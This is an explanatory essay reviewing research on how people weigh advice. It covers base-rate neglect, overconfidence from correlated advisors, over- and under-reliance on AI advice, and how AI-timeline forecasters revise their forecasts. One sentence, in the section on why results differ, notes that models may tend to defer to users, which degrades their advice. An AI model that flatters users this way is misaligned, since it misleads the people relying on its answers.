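People can also revise too much because they neglect what they knew before. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, discuss a well-known problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was green is 41%, but in one study the most common answer, given by 36% of people, was 80%.

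In the cab problem, the witness is effectively an advisor. Someone who raises her estimate from 15% to 80% on the witness's word has moved 65 points when only 26 were justified. She is right that the witness is 80% reliable, but she has ignored that 85% of the cabs are blue.

To tell ignoring the base rate apart from overinference, suppose the witness says "blue" instead. The chance that the cab was blue should rise from 85% to 96%. Someone who overinfers will give a figure above 96%. Someone who ignores the base rate will say 80%, becoming less confident even though the witness agreed with her.

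People sometimes give too little weight to what they already knew, which is called base-rate neglect. In a 1992 experiment, people learned that a coin had a 90% chance of being biased towards heads, and then that it had landed heads in six of ten spins. The probability of a heads bias should have risen to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Ba and colleagues likewise found that people overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to expected evidence. People also moved in the wrong direction nearly three times as often when the evidence confirmed what they already had reason to believe. Ba and colleagues attribute this to attention and imprecision, but base-rate neglect would produce the same pattern.

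Base-rate neglect, the tendency to give earlier information too little weight, produces excess movement without making people too certain. Each piece of news sways them until later news replaces it, so their beliefs never settle. Overinference also produces excess movement, but it makes people too certain. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin with clues that are right 75% of the time, treating each clue as 15% stronger than it is raised movement to 1.16 times the fall in uncertainty. Giving earlier beliefs 15% too little weight raised it to 1.66 times. Excess movement among forecasters could therefore come from fairly mild base-rate neglect.

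Base-rate neglect can't explain the first card experiment, because both decks started at 50% and ignoring the base rate would not have changed people's answers. In the follow-up, people gave the starting probability 98% of its proper weight. Benjamin and colleagues report a larger effect in a pooled analysis of experiments in which people revised repeatedly, with earlier beliefs getting 88% of the proper weight and new evidence only 53%.

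With those weights, people would usually revise too little. In the cab problem, they would revise to only 31%, when the correct answer is 41%. They would revise too much only if they started out very confident and the new evidence was weak. Someone who is 99% sure and gets a contrary clue that is right 60% of the time should drop to 98.5%, but she would drop to 97.9%, roughly twice as far.

### Does this carry over to advice?

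Advice, like the spade, often shows people which way to revise an estimate but not how far. A judge who has guessed 100 coins and hears 200 knows that the advice points upwards. But if she settles on a middling weight, she will move too far for a poor advisor and not far enough for a good one, as the students in the rainfall task did. Those students and the card players had all the information they needed, but they may have been unable to turn it into an exact weight.

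People may be just as insensitive to quality when they choose their sources. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before answering, participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

But unlike a card, an advisor can be incompetent or dishonest. Suppose an advisor's own opinion is right 70% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that he will deliberately say the opposite of what he thinks. His statement is then right only 62% of the time. A judge who starts at 50% and overlooks the chance of deception will move to 70%, which is 8 points too far. If she is too suspicious, she may not move far enough.

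Augenblick and colleagues' theory applies when people know which way the evidence points. When they don't, it generally predicts that they will react too little, because they shift their impression of the evidence towards no effect instead of towards a moderate one. Doubts about advisors could therefore help explain why people usually give advice too little weight, even though they overreact to weak evidence from cards. The theory also assumes that people pay attention to the evidence, but many judges keep their first estimate.

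Another difference is that judges in advice experiments tend to stick to a number they produced themselves, whereas people in the cab problem neglect a percentage that somebody else gave them. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that telling people to start at 80% may not have the same effect as their believing 80%. Fan and colleagues' results point to a similar tension. An advisor's number should be tempting to copy because it is in the same units as the answer, but the judge's own first estimate is in those units too.

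Base-rate neglect could also create strange incentives for advisors who want to persuade. Benjamin and colleagues show that if an audience neglects its earlier beliefs, a persuader whose audience already believes what he wants may do best to withhold even favourable evidence, because any news could make the audience less sure. A persuader facing a hostile audience may gain by revealing evidence against his own case. This result is theoretical, and it assumes the audience can verify whatever the persuader reveals, which is often impossible with an opinion.

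Researchers could test this more directly by asking judges for a probability, then giving them advice from advisors whose known reliability ranges from 51% to 95%. If judges revised their estimates too much after hearing from the 51% advisor, the result from the cards would apply to advice as well. If most of them ignored that advisor, overinference from weak evidence would be a poor explanation for overcorrection after advice.

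## Does advice make people too sure of the revised estimate?

Advice can change how sure a person is as well as her estimate. A judge who guesses 100 coins usually has a rough range in mind, say 80 to 120. An advisor who says 104 gives her little reason to change the guess but some reason to narrow the range. If she narrows it more than the advice warrants, she has overcorrected, even if her weight of advice is zero. People become more confident when advisors agree with them, sometimes even when the agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

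### The best guess and the range around it

Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that researchers have defined taking advice too narrowly by looking only at the best guess. The paper's measure, the "influence of advice", uses the probabilities a person gives to all the possible answers, so it reflects changes in both the best guess and the person's confidence in it.

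In several experiments, researchers varied the advisor's quality and measured how closely the advice agreed with the person's first opinion. When a good advisor largely agreed, people barely changed their best guess, so their accuracy hardly improved, but their confidence rose significantly. Since people are typically overconfident already, this can make them more so. The rise in confidence also suggests that people use advice more than the usual average weight of 0.39 implies, because someone who first estimates 100, hears 104 and stays at 100 is counted as having ignored the advice.

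In the distance experiments by Schultze and colleagues, the gain in confidence after advice shrank as the advice got further from the person's own estimate. People may also pay more attention to agreement than to who is agreeing. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, participants' average confidence was 70 when their decision matched the advice and 55.6 when it didn't, but about 63 whether or not the advisor seemed trustworthy. Some of that 14-point gap may come from easy questions, where the participant and the advisor both tend to be right and the participant would have been confident even without the advice.

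### An example with ranges

Suppose the judge and the advisor each have a typical error of 20 coins, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. An accurate 90% range around the judge's guess of 100 would run from 67 to 133. She gives 80 to 120 as her 90% range, which will contain the true number only 68% of the time.

People often give ranges that are too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, find that people allow fairly well for natural variation in what they are predicting, but not for their own ignorance about it. They know their knowledge is limited but don't know how to widen their ranges to reflect that.

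The advisor now says 104. The best revised estimate is 102, with a typical error of 14, so a range from 79 to 125 has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The table shows what happens if the judge keeps an estimate of 100 and chooses different ranges.

| Judge's "90%" range | Chance that it contains the truth |
|---|---|
| 80 to 120, before the advice | 68% |
| 80 to 120, after the advice | 84% |
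| 86 to 114, after the advice | 67% |
| 90 to 110, after the advice | 52% |

Keeping her original estimate adds little error, because she should have moved it by only two coins. If she also keeps her original range, the advice makes her less overconfident, because a second independent guess near 100 makes it more likely that the truth is near 100. If she narrows the range to about 86 to 114, she is as overconfident as she was before the advice. If she narrows it further, to 90 to 110, she is more overconfident than before.

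So agreement justifies some extra confidence, and the mistake is adding too much. When the guess is close to the best one, overconfidence gets worse if the range shrinks by a larger proportion than the typical error does. Here the typical error falls by 29%. It would fall by only 11% if the advisor's typical error were 40 instead of 20, and by less than 3% if the advisor and judge were equally accurate but their errors had a correlation of 0.9.

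A judge can also become more overconfident by ignoring advice that disagrees with her estimate. If the advisor says 140, the best guess is 120 and a well-calibrated range is 97 to 143. If she ignores him and keeps her range of 80 to 120, it will contain the truth only 50% of the time, although she feels no surer than before. If she moves the usual 39% of the way, to about 116, and keeps the range equally wide, it will contain the truth 82% of the time. Heeding this advisor makes her more accurate and less overconfident, whereas an advisor who says 104 can do little for her accuracy.

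The honest range is equally wide whether the advisor says 104 or 140 because the example assumes that everyone's typical error is known. Real judges are unsure how accurate they and their advisors are, so a large gap between the two estimates should make a judge suspect that at least one of the two people is less accurate than the judge thought. A judge can therefore reasonably be somewhat more confident after close advice than after distant advice.

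### Keeping the opinions that agree

A judge with several advisors can also choose which to listen to. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) asked 170 students to date 24 historical events. The students then saw two, four or eight estimates drawn at random from the answers of 90 other students, and revised their own.

When students received four or eight opinions, their revised dates best matched a rule of dropping the one or two opinions furthest from their own and averaging the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this "egocentric trimming". When students received only two opinions, their answers were closest to the median of all three estimates, including their own.

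The table gives the average error in years. The last three columns show how accurate the students would have been if they had followed a simple rule every time.

| Opinions seen | First estimate | Revised estimate | Average of all | Median of all | Average without the opinion furthest from one's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4 | 51.7 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
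| 8 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 40.2 |

Students who saw eight opinions were 11 years less accurate than if they had used the median, and only about 4 years more accurate than students who saw two.

Dropping distant opinions explains only part of this loss. With eight opinions, a student who always dropped the furthest one and averaged the rest would have been off by 40.2 years, about the same error as averaging everything. Dropping an opinion hurts accuracy more when there are only two, because the student then loses half of the advice. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from students not revising at all. Students kept their first date about 40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of first dates were correct.

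Ignoring extreme opinions can help when a few people guess wildly. With eight opinions, removing the one furthest from the group's consensus would have cut the error to 38.0 years. But the students judged how extreme an opinion was by its distance from their own estimate, which could itself be the wild guess.

The students also gave little weight to the advice as a whole. In a second experiment, 75 students saw two invented opinions, one near their own estimate and one far from it. When both opinions lay on the same side of the student's estimate, the students gave their average a weight of about 0.4. People usually give roughly that much weight to a single advisor. Two independent advisors as accurate as the student would have deserved a combined weight of two-thirds.

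Trimming could also make a judge too confident, because the opinions she keeps are the ones closest to her own. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked judges for ranges only before they saw the advice, so their study can't show whether this happened.

### Advisors who share their errors

*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) reports a later experiment that measured confidence. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three other opinions and could then revise their estimates. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and bet on their final answers, according to the paper's method description, as quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*.

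Yaniv and colleagues showed participants three opinions about a food. Sometimes they drew the opinions at random from earlier participants' answers. At other times they picked opinions close to the participant's own, so the agreement came from the selection and was not evidence about the food. Participants were more accurate after seeing the random opinions but more confident after seeing the selected ones.

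People were also much more likely to keep their first estimate after seeing the selected opinions. Someone who doesn't know how the opinions were chosen has good reason to feel reassured by them. This reassurance is a danger in practice because people often choose their own advisors or hear mostly from those who think as they do.

In *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) studied whether people prefer advisors who tend to make the same mistakes. In six studies, people chose such advisors over independent ones only when it did not make them less accurate. But when they received both kinds of advice one after the other, they generally gave more weight to the advisors who tended to make the same mistakes, even when the independent advisors were more accurate.

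This is mainly because advisors who share errors agree with each other more. Suppose a judge guesses 100. One pair of advisors says 150 and 160, and another says 90 and 220. Both pairs average 155, but her guess is below both of the first pair's estimates, which gives her a reason to raise it. It falls between the second pair's estimates, so she can treat it as a compromise.

The benchmark instead gives less weight to advisors whose errors are correlated. If two advisors are as accurate as the judge but their errors correlate with each other at 0.5, their average should get a weight of 0.57, compared with two-thirds for an independent pair. A judge can wrongly prefer the correlated pair and still move too little after hearing either pair, for example by giving the correlated pair a weight of 0.45 and the independent pair 0.35.

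Shared errors may also help an advisor win trust. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) compares advisors who are equally accurate and agree with the participant equally often overall, but differ in when they agree. An advisor who shares the participant's bias agrees more often when the participant is already confident. Someone who never learns the right answers may take these agreements as a sign that the advisor is good.

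### Counting the same information twice

Advisors can also be dependent because they share a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people allow for this when they can see the overlap. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an imperfect estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, and three intermediaries each reported on one of the other computers. In the control condition, each intermediary passed on that computer's estimate. In the main condition, each reported the average of that estimate and A's.

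Suppose A's estimate is 200 and the other computers' estimates are 100, 120 and 80. The best guess is their average, 125. But in the main condition, the participant sees 200, 150, 160 and 140, which average 162.5. If she settles on that, she gives A a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter. She could avoid this with simple arithmetic, since an intermediary who reports 150 when A's estimate is 200 must have received 100.

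Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 was the correct guess and 1 was a plain average of the visible numbers. The median participant scored 0.68 in the main condition and 0.05 in the control condition. Tripling the stakes barely changed these medians (0.65 and 0.02).

Participants fell into two groups, which the median doesn't show. About 17% were close to correct, while the rest averaged 0.79. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0.00. So most people can allow for repeated information when they notice the problem, but many miss it when they have more numbers to keep track of.

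These participants had made no first estimate of their own, and they gave a best guess, not a range. The experiment therefore shows that repetition pulls guesses too far towards the repeated source, but not that it makes people too sure, though it probably does that too. If each computer has a typical error of 10, the average of four independent numbers has a typical error of 5. Someone who mistakes the four numbers she sees for independent estimates, each with a typical error of 10, will expect an error of 5 from her average, but its typical error is 6.6.

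### Five experts who read one report

Five experts estimate the number of coins in a jar after reading the same report on its size. The report throws off all five estimates by the same amount, typically 9.5 coins, and each expert adds a separate error of about 3.2 coins. Each expert's total error is typically 10 coins, and the experts' errors correlate at 0.9.

When n advisors are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent advisors:

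n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The five experts are equivalent to 5 / 4.6, or about 1.09, independent experts. Averaging their estimates lowers the typical error only from 10 to 9.6, whereas it would fall to 4.5 if they were independent. Even at a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones.

Suppose a judge who has not read the report guesses 100, and the experts' average is 115. Her typical error is 10, and her errors are independent of theirs. The benchmark weight on their average is 0.52, so she should move to about 108, with a calibrated 90% range from 96 to 119.

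Like most people, she favours her own estimate. She gives each expert a weight of 0.08, about half of what would be right for six equally accurate, independent people, and revises her estimate to 106. She has undercorrected by two coins, which hardly matters. But the experts' answers are within a few coins of each other, and she treats them as five independent opinions. The average of six independent estimates would have a typical error of 4.1 coins, so she gives a 90% range of 99 to 113, which will contain the truth only about 65% of the time.

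A person can give experts too little weight and still be too sure of her revised estimate. This can happen because the weight depends on how much she trusts the experts compared with herself, while her confidence depends on how many of them seem to agree. If five experts rely on the same report, discounting each expert's advice does not correct for counting that report five times.

Yaniv and Milyavsky call further advice from people who have consulted one another "more of the same". Suppose the judge had no estimate of her own and had heard from one of these experts. Asking the other four would lower her typical error from 10 to 9.6. Asking one equally good expert who had relied on a separate report would lower it to 7.1.

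## Do people give AI advice too much weight?

People sometimes give AI advice too much weight and sometimes too little. They usually give it too little when the AI is at least as accurate as they are, much as they do with human advisors. But when researchers supply wrong AI answers, many people accept them, even on questions they could have answered correctly alone. Neither result shows how people treat AI in general, because the quality of the advice differs so much between experiments.

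### Too little weight on useful advice

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 Berkeley students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. The students gave a probability for each of the four options, saw an answer from the language model GPT-3.5, then gave new probabilities. In this design, a weight of 1 means becoming certain that the AI is right. A student who gives option B a 40% chance, then moves to 60% after seeing that the AI chose B, has covered 20 of the 60 points between her and certainty, so her weight is 1/3.

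Zhang found that students underweighted the AI's advice by more than 50% and would have scored better by trusting it more, though they should not have become certain, since the AI was sometimes wrong. Whether they thought the advisor was an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" made no significant difference. Those who had used ChatGPT before gave the chatbot somewhat more weight, so the result may partly reflect how new such tools were in April 2023.

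More recently, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) also found underuse in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. They asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting, with help from seven advisors openly presented as artificial. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. The researchers built the advisors from each participant's own results and then changed some of the advisors. For example, one was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was equally accurate but more confident.

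On average, the advisors were as accurate as the participants, so participants should have given their advice a weight of about 0.5. They gave it a weight of 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. The advice still raised accuracy in the first experiment from 42% to 51%. People missed out on the largest potential gains with the best advisor. Its advice improved their accuracy by 16 points, but they finished 6 points below the advisor and 12 points below what they could have achieved by combining both opinions well.

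People had noticed that this advisor was better than they were, but they estimated the gap at 10 points when it was 20. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told people their own accuracy and each advisor's, yet people with the best advisor still finished 10 points short of the best possible result. As in the pairs with equality bias, they adjusted to differences in skill, but not enough. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) likens this to admitting that an advisor knows more on average, but too often deciding that this case is an exception. People also gave extra weight to advisors that expressed more confidence, even when those advisors were no more accurate.

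People can underuse an AI even when they know its record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as in the past, copying it would have raised their accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their accuracy. However, the test statistics imply that the experiment had only about 27 participants.

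Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, according to a working paper by Agarwal and three colleagues, quoted in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, which can cause the opposite error. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both start at 50% and move to 80% because of the same shadow on a scan. The radiologist should stay at 80% when she sees the AI's estimate. If she treats it as separate evidence and gives its odds half weight, she will overcorrect to 89%, even though she has discounted the AI's estimate.

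### Wrong answers about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when the advice is almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so the model nearly always got them wrong.

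In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. When the researchers did not pay for accuracy, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so access to AI must have reduced the number of correct answers by about 18 per 100 questions.

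One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment for accuracy, people's confidence averaged 29.6 and they were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they were right 10% of the time.

In the last three experiments, the researchers offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

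| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: AI on request | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: AI on request, with payment reminders | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: AI advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people raised their accuracy with AI by 5 to 7 points, but they remained much less accurate than paid people without it. In Study 3, unpaid people asked for advice on 5.3 of the six questions and paid people on 4.5. Payment also raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%, but paid people without AI declined 41%. At these rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 3 cents. Some people who rejected the advice may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

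Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually found chatbots reliable has some reason to expect a correct answer about a film. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If they reported their confidence sincerely, they were right to answer, and their mistake was to believe the AI. How unreasonable that was depends on how often AI is right about questions that the person asking would consider similar.

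### Following an AI on easy questions

Lack of knowledge is a less plausible explanation for following bad AI advice when people can see the right answer for themselves. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images. People could do this perfectly without help, so the benchmark weight on the AI's advice was zero, but a substantial share of the workers followed its wrong recommendations.

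In *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, an earlier version covering three studies, Liel and Zalmanson (2023) found that workers followed bad advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, so they rejected most of it. They were more likely to follow it when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

Workers seem to have conformed partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. They conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on the real world. This is consistent with social pressure, which people may resist when more is at stake, but also with inattention, since people take more care over decisions that matter.

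Attitudes to AI may also affect how people use its advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half AI-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among people who thought the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Among those who thought it came from humans, trust in humans made no difference to accuracy. People who like AI may differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that their attitudes caused the errors.

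### The same weight for every forecast

Overuse and underuse can also come from a single habit. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people use an algorithm's predictions when they sometimes have information it lacks. The researchers expected people to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they had useful private information. They call this "naïve advice-weighting".

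Suppose a shop manager predicts that two products will each sell 140 units, and an algorithm predicts 100 for each. For the first product, she is only guessing, and 100 is the best available forecast. For the second, she knows that a local festival will add 40 sales that the algorithm hasn't taken into account, so 140 is the best forecast. If she always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5, she will predict 120 both times, underweighting its advice on the first product and overweighting it on the second. The two errors cancel out in the mean weight, as they do when partners of unequal skill simply average their estimates.

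In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As the researchers had expected, participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then tested two remedies. In the second experiment, telling participants which factors the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even when they could not see how the algorithm worked. A manager who knows that a forecast already allows for a product's price has no reason to adjust for it again. In the third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards changing the algorithm's forecast only in response to their private information. This reduced the error by 34%.

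The second method can produce forecasts that averaging cannot. Suppose the manager expects 80 ordinary sales plus 40 from the festival, for a total of 120. The algorithm predicts 100 ordinary sales, and it is much better than she is at predicting these. She should add her 40 to the algorithm's 100, which gives 140. Her weight of advice is then −1, although she has made full use of the algorithm's prediction. The method works only if her private information is sound. If she exaggerates the effect of the festival, she will make a good forecast worse.

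*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which an AI's helpfulness depends partly on what it adds to what the person already knows. The AI's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much weight its advice deserves.

### Several AI advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make binary predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one, but five brought no further gain.

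If the AIs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time in a panel of three and 84% in a panel of five. But the AIs were simple models trained on data from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, like the five experts who had all read one report.

When several AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. Giving the AIs a more human style made them seem more useful in some tasks but did not increase conformity on average.

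### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the advice explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Zhang and the Milano-Bicocca team used advisors that deserved more weight than people gave them. The AI in the film experiments was nearly always wrong, and the guidance on faces was no more accurate than chance. Researchers can't detect underuse when all the advice is wrong, and the photograph experiments couldn't detect overuse because their advice was always correct.

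Answering before seeing the advice may also matter. Zhang's students and the people who judged the moving dots had already committed to an answer, which tends to make people revise less. In the film and face experiments, people could see the advice before answering, so nobody can calculate a weight of advice for them. However, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first and still relied too much on AIs that agreed, so answering first does not reliably prevent overuse. Sharing that first answer with a model that tends to defer to users may even make the advice worse.

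Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same advice and asking only half of them to answer first.

The type of answer also matters, because people choosing between options, as in the visual task with pairs, can't move partway towards the AI's answer. Someone who thinks an AI has a 51% chance of being right on a two-option question should choose its answer. A person who adopts an AI's choice may therefore trust it no more than someone who moves a third of the way towards its numerical estimate. But people can also follow AI too little when choosing between answers, as the participants who knew about the AI's 76% record did.

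### What changes as models improve

With a better model, the same deference would probably have made people in the film experiments much more accurate. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed to identify the car that one character drives, but they often answered the other questions correctly. If an AI got five of the six right, people who copied it would score 83%, about three times what people managed alone.

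Suppose someone answers 65% of two-option questions correctly, and her errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose also that when they disagree, she sides with the AI half the time, however accurate it is.

| AI's accuracy | How often the AI is right when they disagree | Her accuracy with this habit | Accuracy if she always sided with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 60% | 65% |
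| 70% | 56% | 67.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 83% | 77.5% | 90% |
| 97% | 95% | 81% | 97% |

She follows the weakest AI too often and the other three not often enough. As the AI improves, the same habit turns from overuse into underuse, and the harm from underuse grows.

People can also end up giving a better model too much weight, because they may bring it harder questions. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. She learns to side with the model in nine out of ten disagreements, which raises her accuracy to about 87%. If she does the same in a field where the model is right only 55% of the time and she is still right 65% of the time, her accuracy will fall to 56%, and she would do better to ignore the model.

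## Do AI forecasters overcorrect when experts change their minds?

People who forecast AI progress watch each other closely, and in November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier. Some may have moved them too far, but nobody has a good enough record of forecasts to show it. Most documented errors are in the opposite direction. In a large tournament that rewarded persuasion, experts and skilled forecasters barely changed each other's minds, and over the 18 months to October 2026 most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

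### How forecasts spread

An AI forecaster has usually seen many other people's dates before she settles on her own, so nobody can calculate her weight of advice.

The most visible advice is the community median, the middle forecast when all are ordered by date. On the prediction website Metaculus, the median date for the first "truly general AI" fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. Some people use this number as a shortcut. In September 2026, a reader of the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, praised the group's detailed analysis but preferred "much cruder measures", including the Metaculus date, which was then February 2033.

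Advice also comes from expert panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters every month. In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the panel returned for the first time to a question from its opening round in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question shows how people revise their estimates, but the panellists had also seen months of news by then, so we can't tell from the change what they learned from one another.

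Forecasters pick up assumptions as well as dates from influential models. The AI Futures Project publishes a model whose settings readers can change. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his own dates between those of two of the model's authors, and a reader asked him for his settings. After looking more closely, he decided that his views on both milestones were close to one author's, and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

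### A tournament built for persuasion

The closest thing to a controlled test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar reports 169 participants, 89 of them experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about the future. Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

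The groups disagreed most about AI. By the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), found "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate.

If each group had treated the other as an equally good advisor, both would have ended between about 1% and 2%, depending on whether they averaged the odds or the percentages. But the participants had also heard each other's reasons, and anyone who found those reasons weak had some justification for keeping their original estimate. Nobody can know which group was more accurate until long after the tournament.

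Some of the shorter-range questions already have answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One outcome can't show that either group reasoned badly, but the superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved towards the experts' estimate, and more accurate still if they had gone above it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters also gave only a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, on a question that depends on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists.

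### Frequent, small revisions

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament to study how people revise their forecasts. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first forecast or make large, infrequent revisions. The study did not isolate how forecasters responded to advice.

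Small revisions are partly a result of skill. The people who made them did better because their first forecasts were better, and someone who starts near the right answer needs to revise less.

A small step is not always the right response to news. Suppose a report justifies raising a probability from 20% to 50%, and a cautious forecaster raises hers by five points a week. After the first step, she already knows that she will take five more in the same direction, so she should go to 50% at once.

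### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since revised its forecasts both earlier and later.

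| Date | Revision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Later: autonomous AI research in the early 2030s, superintelligence around 2034 | Progress was slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Earlier: Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Evidence from the previous three months |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and company revenue |
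| November 2026 | Much earlier: a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | A report by the evaluator METR |

The rows cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is more demanding and is reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

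Some data supported the move to later dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported the later dates as a reprieve. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed but they were somewhat more confident in them.

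The forecasts changed sharply less than three months later. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. Kokotajlo's median had moved one to two years earlier, which cut the remaining wait, counted from November, from about 26 months to at most 14. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

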